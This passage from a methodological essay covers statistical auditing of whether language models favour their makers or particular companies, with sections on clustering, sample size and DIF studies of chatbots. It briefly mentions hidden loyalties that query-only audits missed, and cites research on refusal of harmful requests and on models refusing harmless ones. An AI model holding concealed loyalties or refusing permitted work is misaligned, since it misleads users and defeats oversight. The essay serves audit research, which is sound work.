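Suppose the 500 verdicts in the company X example came from 50 wordings, each run ten times and naming only one of the companies. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 250 verdicts on X carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The chi-square falls from 16.9 to about 3.1, and the p-value rises from 0.00004 to 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for delta widens from (1.1, 3.0) to (−0.2, 4.4), and the item drops from the ETS category for large DIF to the category for negligible DIF. Matching on leniency may remove some of the resemblance between runs, so the design effect should use only the correlation that remains within the bands.

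With the same correlation, an auditor who wants 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.53 has these options:

| Runs of each wording | Design effect | Wordings per company | Runs per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 347 | 347 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 260 | 520 |
| 5 | 3 | 208 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 191 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 175 | 17,500 |

Repeating one wording, however many times, gives the auditor no more information than 1/ρ independent verdicts, which here is two. Reducing the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, lowers that limit because it makes the runs more alike.

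A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, with ten ratings for each. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations between ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Checking answers is a different task from judging companies, so an auditor should estimate the correlation from the audit's own data.

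Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, found a lower correlation on a more similar task. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, asked four chatbots with web search to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in European cities, running each of 120 prompts five times on each chatbot. Whether an answer named an individual had a within-prompt correlation of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

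Correcting for clustering changed one of the study's conclusions. In nine pairs of prompts that were translations of each other, 37% of answers to the English versions named an individual, compared with 16% of answers to the local-language versions. The p-value for this difference was 0.0000073 when the test treated the 360 answers as independent and 0.074 after the correction.

### Putting every company into every wording

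An auditor can avoid most of this cost by running every wording with both companies, so that a wording's general pull cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the part of the wording's effect that differs between the companies. If ρ₂ is the correlation between verdicts on different companies under the same wording, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × ρ₂.

For an odds ratio of 1.53 around the halfway mark, the auditor is looking for a gap of about 45% against 55%. With ten runs per wording and company, and ρ still at 0.5, the requirements are:

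| Design | Design effect | Wordings in total | Runs per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wording names one company | 5.5 | 382 | 1,900 |
| Each wording names both, ρ₂ = 0.4 | 1.5 | 52 | 520 |
| Each wording names both, ρ₂ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 175 |

In the last row, each wording affects both companies identically, so the design does better than independent verdicts would. Real wordings probably won't affect both companies identically. For example, a prompt about broken promises might trigger associations with a scandal at only one of them.

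The same advantage applies to comparisons between models. Żatuchin gave all four chatbots the same prompts and points out that clustering by prompt then makes the comparison more precise, so it would be a mistake to correct for it with the ordinary design effect. An audit that uses a double difference should therefore give the tested model and the comparison models the same wordings.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to one question and the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models with scores near 50% must typically differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result. Either comparing their answers problem by problem or averaging many runs reduces the required difference to 8 points. Doing both reduces it to between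 2 and 4 points.

In paired comparisons across many benchmarks, Wang found that the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This may be consistent with Zhang and Martinez's finding that extra runs add very little, because much of the resemblance between runs of the same question probably comes from the question's difficulty, and pairing removes that effect.

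### What more runs cannot improve

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variation in scores by source to show what kind of data to collect more of. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates it with simulated data in which language models rate requests written by learners of English. The error variance of the average rating is

0.052 / prompts + 0.154 / models + 0.072 / (prompts × models) + 0.108 / (prompts × models × runs).

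More runs shrink only the last term. One run of one model with one prompt has a reliability of 0.74, where 1 means no error. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Four runs split across two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, uses the same theory to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

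Kishore's numbers are only illustrations, and they treat models as interchangeable raters. An auditor who asks whether Claude favours Anthropic cannot reduce the error by averaging Claude with Grok. What the auditor needs more of depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the auditor needs many of |
|---|---|
| This model favours A on these stories with these wordings | Runs |
| It would also do so with other wordings | Wordings |
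| It would also do so on other stories about A | Stories about A |
| A's models in general favour A | Models from A |
| Developers' models in general favour their makers | Developers |

Suppose a model's favour towards A, in points on a 1-to-5 scale, varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 30 stories, the average has a standard error of at least 0.5/√30, or about 0.09, even if the auditor runs each story a million times. Similarly, a study that reports 630 runs of six models as its sample has a sample of six for claims about models in general.

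The shortage is worst for claims about developers. Suppose an auditor collects one verdict on a story about A from each of three models made by A and 18 other models. Under Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, the evidence of favour towards A can be significant at the 5% level in only two situations. Either all three of A's models excuse A and at most five of the others do, or two of A's models excuse A and at most one of the others does. Averaging over many stories makes each model's score more precise, but the auditor still has only three models from A.

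In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested a benchmark of harmful requests for DIF between developers by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They left out developers with fewer than eight models, a cutoff they call pragmatic and "not a validated sample-size requirement". By the formula for one item, groups of 21 and 11 give 80% power only for odds ratios of about 8 or more, such as rates of 26% and 74%. This overstates the power, because models from one developer share training methods and are not independent test-takers.

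The limits are even stricter if the analyst treats each developer as a single unit. Suppose A's models favour A more than any of six other developers' models do. If A's models did not differ systematically from the others, A would still rank first one time in seven by chance, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.14.

A joint test of all seven developers can be much stronger. There are 5,040 ways to pair the developers with the companies. If ownership made no difference, the true pairing would be no more likely than any other to produce the largest total favour. If its total were larger than all the others, the p-value would be about 0.0002. That would be strong evidence that models tend to favour their makers, but it would not identify which ones do.

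### Analysing answers that come in clusters

The simplest safe analysis is to average the runs within each cluster and treat the averages as the data. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, rephrased each questionnaire item on depression or anxiety five times. It averaged the results for each of 42 symptoms and compared these averages in its tests. This treats all prompts about a symptom as perfectly correlated, so it probably overstates the uncertainty.

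Clustered standard errors instead estimate the correlation between answers from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale, on which perfectly correlated answers within a cluster count as one observation and unrelated answers count separately. They need many clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50. It warns that with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

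A mixed model adds terms for the wording to the logistic regression:

log-odds = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + u + v × group.

Here u is how much a wording increases leniency in general, and v is how much it strengthens or weakens the effect of the company's name. The analyst assumes that both are normally distributed and estimates the spread of each. If the name matters more under some wordings than others, leaving out v makes b2 look more precise than it is.

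The analyst can add similar terms for stories and models, but a handful of models is too few to estimate how much models vary. In Kishore's example, with three models, the 95% interval for the variance between models ran from 0.02 to 4.14. The analyst can instead treat the models as fixed, which restricts the conclusion to the models tested. In the example, this raised the reliability of a design with four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98, because the analyst no longer had to allow for differences from untested models.

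The cluster bootstrap avoids assumptions about the distribution of these effects:

1. Draw wordings at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every run of each wording drawn, for both companies.
3. Calculate the gap between the companies.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval.

Drawing individual answers instead of whole wordings would defeat the purpose. Żatuchin found that it made the intervals about a third too narrow.

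A permutation test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the names made no difference. When every wording names both companies, the analyst swaps the two companies' results in a random selection of wordings, recalculates the average gap, and repeats. The p-value is the share of these rearrangements with a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. Five wordings allow 32 rearrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, no matter how many runs each wording has. Żatuchin's nine translated pairs gave a p-value of 0.095 on this test, close to the 0.074 from the design effect.

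Shuffling individual runs within each wording would allow smaller p-values, but it tests only whether the name matters in the wordings the auditor used. Swapping whole wordings tests whether the effect is consistent enough to expect it in other wordings.

Stewart and colleagues had a small sample, so they used simulation to set the threshold for flagging an item. They generated 5,000 datasets without DIF from their fitted model and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums, which also corrects for testing hundreds of items. However, the simulated models were independent, so the threshold may be too low for models that share a developer.

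### Favouritism that appears in few prompts

A model might favour company X only on certain topics or for certain users. If the favouritism appears in a fraction q of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / q.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the favouritism at least once, an auditor needs 29 prompts if it appears in 10% of prompts, 299 if it appears in 1% and about 3,000 if it appears in 0.1%. Conversely, if 520 prompts show no favouritism, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 0.6% of prompts like those. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

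The prompts must differ from one another. If 1% of prompts have wording that triggers the favouritism, 300 prompts run once each have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 30 prompts run ten times each, the chance is 26%.

The rule also works only if the auditor can recognise favouritism from a single answer. That might be possible if the model suddenly urged a user to buy X's shares, but an ordinary lenient verdict would not stand out. Suppose a model excuses every company half the time, except that in 1% of prompts it always excuses X. It then excuses X 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, and detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 157,000 independent verdicts per company.

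Choosing better prompts can help far more than adding prompts. In Kaur's analysis, the value of a clean result, meaning one with no harmful output, depends on how differently a test would turn out for a safe model and an unsafe one. One clean trial of a procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as clean results on about 4,400 prompts that each draw it from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and from a safe one once in 2,000. A procedure that succeeded equally often with both would provide no evidence. An auditor should likewise look for prompts on which a biased model would favour X and an unbiased one would not. A leading question that makes every model praise X is useless.

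The narrow conditions under which a model shows a loyalty are hard to guess. In a 2026 study, audits limited to querying the models mostly missed loyalties that appeared under such conditions.

When single answers are ambiguous, a two-stage search takes fewer responses than measuring the average. The auditor runs many prompts a few times with each company's name, then reruns only the prompts with the widest gaps many times. The gaps should be estimated from the new runs alone, because among several hundred prompts a few will show wide gaps by chance.

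## Psychometric tests already run on language models

Researchers have run DIF tests and factor analyses on language models, but not to find out whether a model favours a particular company, country or person. They have compared chatbots with students, simulated people with real ones, and versions of the same benchmark in different languages. One team compared models from two developers, but using harmful requests rather than stories about the developers.

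These studies are still useful to an auditor. The comparison with students shows how easily an analyst can get the direction of a bias backwards. The translated benchmarks show how hard DIF is to interpret when many of a test's items have it, and the simulated people show what happens when respondents differ too little from one another.

### Chatbots against students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, treated students as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They used a 22-question chemistry test (931 high-school students) and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam (over 4,800 examinees). Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times in separate sessions. The researchers pooled the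 120 answer sheets for each test, but these came from only six chatbots, so the effective sample size was probably far below 120.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which matched respondents by their scores on the other questions, flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 quantitative ones. Logistic regression flagged 10 in each test.

To see how many flags might be false, the researchers ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis on data where the effect cannot exist. They replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen human examinees and searched for DIF between them and the other examinees, repeating this 50 times for each test. Any flag was a false alarm, because the two groups differed only by chance.

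The Mantel-Haenszel procedure falsely flagged many questions in one or two runs and a few questions in 8% to 10% of the runs. Logistic regression falsely flagged none on the entrance exam. The researchers concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure was too noisy to use alone and recommended logistic regression.

Their counts don't clearly support this. Over all questions and runs, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure raised a false alarm about 3% of the time, below the 5% its significance level allows. The two methods also had very different effect-size thresholds. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure could flag an odds ratio of 1.5, while logistic regression required pseudo-R² to rise by at least 0.035. In a sample of 1,000 in which 70% answer correctly, a rise that large requires a chi-square of about 43, while 6 is enough for significance at the 5% level. Logistic regression may have looked more reliable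 mainly because its threshold was so high.

Even so, it falsely flagged three chemistry questions in 16% to 22% of the placebo runs. The researchers traced this to low item-total correlation, the correlation between an item and the score on the rest of the test. These questions had correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, while questions above 0.20 were stable. The researchers therefore advise testing only items with a correlation of at least 0.20. Matching does little for items with lower correlations, because the matching score hardly predicts the answer.

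The three questions were also very easy, with over 90% of students answering correctly. Pseudo-R² is more volatile when there are few wrong answers. If 93% of the 1,000 answer correctly, the required chi-square drops from 43 to about 18. The equivalent in an audit would be an allegation so trivial that the model excuses almost every company. The auditor should drop such items before testing.

An audit would need a different placebo group. The placebo test could not detect false alarms caused by repeated runs, because the 60 examinees were independent, while the chatbots' answer sheets came in clusters of 20 from the same model. To create one that could, an auditor could take the runs that name the comparison company, randomly relabel half of the wordings as if they named X, and repeat the full analysis.

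### Two methods that point in opposite directions

Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. Where one method found that chatbots did better than equally able students, the other found that they did worse. Here are four of the chemistry questions:

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Logistic regression favours | Mantel-Haenszel favours |
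|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Students | Chatbots |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbots | Students |

The raw success rates agree with logistic regression on all ten chemistry questions it flagged. They contradict Mantel-Haenszel on all 17 of its own.

Matching can legitimately reverse a raw gap when one group is much more able overall, but the averages here were close, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots. Both methods used the same kind of matching score. Logistic regression classed the DIF on all four questions in the table as uniform, the type on which the two methods should agree.

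Reversed coding is the most likely explanation for the disagreement. An odds ratio above 1 usually means that a question favours the reference group, and *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) follows this convention. Zeinfeld and colleagues state the same rule, but their results look as if the program had treated the students as the focal group. They instead took the disagreement as a sign of statistical artefacts, and they cite questions 6 and 7 as cases where chatbots had an advantage after matching despite lower raw scores. If the coding was reversed, those two questions do not show such an advantage. The placebo results would not be affected, because a false alarm counts whichever group it favours.

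The same mistake in an audit would make favouritism look like hostility. Auditors can guard against this by printing the raw rates beside the matched results. They can also add runs with a system prompt instructing the model to favour X, and check that the analysis shows a bias toward X.

Two chemistry experts then tried to explain the logistic regression flags. They concluded that chatbots did relatively well at applying formal rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and relatively badly at reading diagrams, interpreting subtle wording and doing long calculations. However, the experts knew which group each question favoured, and people can usually find a reason for a result they already know. They also did not examine unflagged questions for comparison. Reviewers in an audit should see flagged and unflagged stories mixed together, without labels.

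### Models from two developers

The closest precedent for Design A is the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models by Stewart and colleagues. The items were 398 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and a model passed an item only if two judge models both gave its response a perfect safety score. With models matched on overall tendency to refuse, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 requests for differential item functioning, and logistic regression flagged 17.

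Most of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched models on separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Mantel-Haenszel then flagged one request, and logistic regression flagged two.

The overall score mixed different tendencies. Refusal of direct requests correlated at 0.79 with refusal of requests in a scenario, but the copyright items correlated with these two at only 0.45 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. A model that refuses dangerous requests but recites song lyrics can have the same total as one that does the reverse, so matching on the total treats them as alike.

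Narrower matching can also hide a real difference between developers. If one developer's models were lax about every hacking request, matching models on their hacking scores would remove the evidence. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not claim the developers are the same. When they matched within seven subject areas, cybercrime had the most remaining flags, two from Mantel-Haenszel and four from logistic regression.

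An auditor could use both kinds of matching to check whether A's models are lenient about A or only about the topics of A's stories. The topic score must leave out the stories about A, or it will include any favouritism toward A.

The researchers also compared closed models with open-weight ones and found impact without DIF. Closed models scored higher on average, 0.78 against 0.51, but no request showed DIF.

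### When a third or half of a test shows DIF

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated about 100 language models as test-takers and the test languages as groups. The models answered 250 school mathematics problems from the MGSM benchmark, in 11 languages, and 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU, in seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones.

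The researchers fitted a Rasch model separately for each language. They put the difficulties on one scale by using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was easier or harder than in English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
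| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift, in logits | 1.14 | 1.50 |

These shifts are large. The ETS threshold for large DIF corresponds to about 0.64 logits. Among flagged questions, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points for a test-taker whose ability matched the question's difficulty.

A flag normally marks an exception, so a test with flags on a third or half of its questions is hard to interpret. Dhar and colleagues argue that the problem lies in specific questions, which someone could retranslate or remove. Their argument depends on the anchors being fair, which stable ranks don't guarantee. If translation into Swahili made every anchor harder by the same amount, the anchors' ranks would not change. The analysis would treat the shift as a general weakness in Swahili, and questions that translation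 had not made harder would appear to have become easier.

The percentages also exclude the anchors. If all the anchors are fair, DIF affects about 36% of all MGSM questions and 24% of all MMLU questions. Most questions are then fair, which is the usual condition for finding a reliable zero point without known anchors. For Swahili on MMLU, however, DIF affects about 52% of questions even if all the anchors are fair, so the condition fails.

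In an audit, the flag rate for company X would mean little without a comparison. If swapping the names of two ordinary companies flags a third of the items, the same rate for X is unremarkable. The auditor should run the same analysis on several pairs of ordinary companies and check whether X stands out in the number and direction of its flags.

This design uses all the models together to make the estimate for each language, so DIF is a difference that the models broadly share. If an auditor copied the design exactly but replaced the languages with company names, that shared difference would mostly be each company's general reputation. To find one model's favouritism, the auditor would need Design B and a double difference.

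Difficulty was at least fairly stable across languages. Dhar and colleagues measured how well the languages' rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. On MGSM, the 2PL, which estimates both difficulty and discrimination, gave agreement of 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. The researchers found no stable anchors for discrimination, so they tested only difficulty for DIF. An auditor with about 100 models would probably also be unable to test for favouritism that grows or shrinks with leniency.

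### Models that prefer an answer

Some patterns that look like a preference about the subject come from a preference for a particular answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found this with a latent space item response model, which places models and items on one map. It extends the Rasch model with a distance:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall performance + item's easiness − distance between model and item.

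If the first two terms add up to 2, the chance of a correct answer is 82% at a distance of 0.5 and 50% at a distance of 2. Models near an item do better on it than their overall performance predicts.

In Design A, a favourable verdict would replace the correct answer. If the map placed all of Anthropic's models unusually close to the stories about Anthropic, that would suggest favouritism, and the analyst would not have to define groups beforehand. The benchmark results show why the analyst would still have to find out what the closeness meant.

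The researchers mapped 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. In some tasks, the questions split into two clusters according to whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No". On a task about who is lying, one model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. Another did the opposite. A test using only one half of the questions would make one model look highly able and the other unable, though neither pattern suggests that the model reasoned its way to its answers.

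An audit is vulnerable to the same problem. A chatbot that answers yes to every question will agree that company X handled a recall responsibly and that company Y misled its customers, so its answers will seem to favour X even though it has no bias toward either company. Auditors can detect this by swapping the names within each question, or by making "yes" the favourable answer in half of the questions.

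In a separate experiment with 18 models, scoring the letter of an option produced stronger clustering by correct answer than scoring its text, even though the prompt was the same.

Statistical correction is possible but changes the results a great deal. Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do better on questions with a particular correct answer. Two models that differed by only 14 correct answers ranked 396th and 344th with this tendency included, but 814th and 97th without it. In the smaller experiment, correcting for letters moved the letter-scored rankings further from those given by a fairer format, text scoring without letters. The correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88 (both figures leave out one very weak model). Balancing the questions in advance is therefore safer than adjusting the scores afterwards.

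### Human questionnaires and tests made for models

A tendency to agree was also one of the first problems researchers found when they gave chatbots personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old models. It compared agreement with statements such as "I am extraverted" to agreement with reversed ones such as "I am introverted". On its measure of agree bias, consistent answers score about 0 and strong agreement with every statement scores 4. People averaged close to 0, while the chatbots scored between 0.6 and 1.5.

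The researchers then had each chatbot answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, to test whether the answers had the five factors that psychologists find in people, namely extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They required a CFI of at least 0.95, but the best result with a single factor for each trait was 0.78, for GPT-4.

Because of this failure, Sühr and colleagues did not test measurement invariance with a multigroup factor analysis. Comparing groups is pointless if the factor model does not fit each one.

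People's answers did not fit that simple model either, with a CFI of 0.79. A model with three narrower components within each trait gives stronger evidence of a difference, since it raised the CFI to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4. A further version with a factor for the tendency to agree fit people's answers acceptably or nearly so, but the estimation failed for every chatbot.

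Two details matter for Design B. First, reliability was high even where the fit was poor. Llama 2 had a Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely items vary together, of 0.94 but a CFI of only 0.49. Items can therefore vary together without measuring the intended trait. Second, when the researchers removed the personas, the chatbots' answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. An auditor who only reruns one prompt may likewise find almost no differences in leniency to match on.

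Several of the same researchers draw a general conclusion in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a position paper first posted in 2025. They compare a personality test on a chatbot to a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They also argue that a human-like average proves very little. Average human scores lie near the middle of the scale, and a chatbot that always chooses the same option will also score near the middle once the analyst flips the scores on the reversed items. They want researchers to define traits for AI systems and build tests around those traits.

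Advocates of adapted questionnaires reply that models' answers are stable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, summarises studies in which a model gave broadly the same profile each time and different models gave recognisably different ones. Advocates also argue that the failure may be limited to a particular questionnaire or to weak models. The 2023 study found lower reliability than earlier work that gave Google's PaLM models a 300-item test, and Sühr and colleagues accept that the longer test or the better models might explain the difference. A third reply is to change the format. According to Contreras, short scenarios bring a model's answers closer to its behaviour, though a gap remains.

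Contreras then followed the sceptics' recommendation and wrote 300 items about behaviour that varies among language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, and weighted the runs so that each model counted once. He found five factors, which he called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They were almost identical in the two halves of the data, and every alpha was at least 0.93. But the factor models fit the data poorly, with a CFI of 0.53 for a strict model and 0.65 for a looser one.

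The bigger problem was that the models' answers hardly predicted their behaviour. When 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary prompts, the average correlation between the ratings and the models' descriptions of themselves was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, though even that was uncertain with 25 models. The ratings were also imperfect, but they were reliable enough for correlations of 0.55 or more to have been possible.

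So a test designed for models can fail in the same way as one designed for people. Part of the problem seems to be asking models to describe themselves. A model's agreement with "I treat all companies equally" would be weak evidence about how it treats them, so an audit should instead use tasks such as judging an allegation or advising a customer.

The dispute over human traits matters less for such an audit than for a claim that a chatbot is extraverted. An auditor compares one model's verdicts on two companies, or two developers' models on one story, and does not need a human scale. The audit still requires invariance because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, the requirement applies between models too. An auditor using Design A therefore has to show that the anchor stories measure the same kind of leniency in every developer's models.

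### Simulated respondents

The most favourable evidence for using human questionnaires comes from studies where a model impersonates many different people. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports four preregistered studies in which GPT-4o-mini answered as about 300 British residents of specified ages and genders. The researchers compared the results with real samples, and the agreement varied a lot:

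| Questionnaire | Invariance between real and simulated people |
|---|---|
| Existing scale on awareness of climate change | None, as even the configural step failed |
| Existing scale on computing skills | Configural, and partly metric |
| Two new scales, developed from simulated answers | Scalar |

The new scales' success is impressive because the researchers collected the human answers afterwards, so the model could not have learned them. But they had built those scales from items that behaved well in the simulated data. The paper recommends simulation for drafting questionnaires, not as a substitute for testing them on people.

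Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated at over 0.7 with those from college students. But the standard deviation of ability was 0.29 to 0.58 for the models, compared with 0.98 for the students. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), real people chose the lowest rating for their own computer skills 21% of the time, compared with 0.2% for simulated people.

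Matching works less well when runs differ little in leniency. Suppose an audit's anchors measure each run's leniency with an error of 0.5. If true leniency has a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for 80% of the variation in the matching score. If the standard deviation is only 0.4, the share falls to 39%, and matching removes less than half of a real difference in leniency between two sets of runs. The auditor can increase this variation by using system prompts that range from harsh to gentle.

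When simulated people show DIF, it may differ from the DIF found in real people. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, four models answered a depression questionnaire as people from different demographic groups. Some items showed DIF between male and female personas, but the patterns differed from those in human data. The analysis suggested that sampling variation might explain the patterns better than item wording does.

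A simple statistical baseline helps to judge results like these. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer questionnaires about work. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for reproducing the statistical patterns in the employees' own answers, while a statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models matched the factors in the human answers no better than chance.

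The same study includes an experiment much closer to a name swap. The researchers changed one detail of an employee's profile, kept the rest, and measured how far the answers moved in human standard deviations. Changing whether the person was a manager moved them by 0.49, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, and changing the gender moved them by only 0.06.

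## Experiments that change only the name or the model's stated identity

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of an employee's profile, any shift in a model's answers could come only from that detail or from chance. An auditor can run the same experiment with the name of a company, country or politician. If the rest of the text determines the right answer, changing the name should not change the model's answer, so a consistent shift is evidence of bias. Because the auditor assigns the names, the comparison needs no statistical matching.

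Swapping names does not separate a model's favouritism from the effect of the entity's general reputation. One team therefore kept the names fixed and changed the identity the prompt gave the model, for example by telling an OpenAI model that it was Google's Gemini.

### Equal scores in place of a matching score

*Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025), a study from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, explicitly links this kind of experiment to exam fairness. It applies differential test functioning, the equivalent of DIF for a whole test, to people who use the scores. The study asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose which of two pupils deserved a mathematics award. Both pupils had the same total on the same 20 questions, but one had a first name common among white Americans and the other a first name common among Black Americans.

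The pupils' equal totals serve as the matching score. But the pupils had answered different questions correctly, so one might look stronger. To cancel this out, each pair of answer patterns appeared in four prompts, with each pattern assigned to each name and the names in both orders. With 125 pairs at each of four score levels, this made 2,000 prompts. GPT-3.5 picked the Black pupil in 1,061 of the 1,596 cases where it made a choice, or 66.5%. GPT-4 picked the Black pupil in 291 of 567, which is consistent with chance.

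GPT-4 declined to choose in the other 1,433 cases, and the test leaves these out. If it declined more often when the white pupil had the more impressive answers, for example, the remaining choices could misleadingly look balanced. The prompts also share only ten names, so any general claim about Black and white names rests on five of each. A DIF analysis could treat the four score levels as bands and check whether the odds ratio differs between them. GPT-3.5's preference appeared at every level.

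### A billion swapped names

The largest experiment of this kind is by Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They used the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies, and 228 countries and territories, with four tasks for each type. For every task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences with a placeholder for the name. One sentence describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for verification, and the model being tested must label the country's action "credible" or "not credible". The researchers put every name into every sentence for its type. They tested 16 open-weight models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four prompt formats, which produced 1.9 billion results.

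They calculated each entity's score in three steps:

1. Give each label a number, with higher numbers for better labels, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". Average these numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each label.
2. Compare the result with those for all other entities in the same sentence: standardised score = (score − sentence mean) / sentence standard deviation.
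3. Average the standardised scores over the sentences in a task, and then over the four tasks.

Suppose a model gives "credible" a 12% probability when the sentence names Sweden. Sweden's score is 1.12. If the countries' scores average 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.04, Sweden's standardised score is +1.5.

Subtracting the sentence mean removes the model's leniency and the effect of the sentence, since the mean contains both. Averaging over 1,000 sentences reduces the noise. The result is still the sum of common reputation and targeted favouritism. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may reflect something like knowledge of the world rather than unfairness.

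| Groups compared | Average score, first group | Average score, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Left and centre politicians / right and far-right politicians | 0.040 | −0.052 |
| Female politicians / male politicians | 0.075 | −0.019 |
| Western industrialised countries / Global South | 0.277 | −0.053 |
| Western companies / companies from the Global South | 0.045 | −0.023 |

Scores for individual entities varied more widely. Google scored +0.82, while PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, scored −0.59. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern had the highest score (+0.55) and Donald Trump the lowest (−0.87).

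The broad patterns ran in the same direction in models from American and Chinese developers, and in all three languages. China and Russia even scored lower when the prompts were in their own languages. A preference that all developers' models share counts as reputation, so most of these differences probably aren't favouritism. The researchers have published their data, so an analyst could use DIF to look for any favouritism that remains. The 16 models include nine from Alibaba and five from Meta, so the analyst could calculate the double difference for China and the United States, sentence by sentence.

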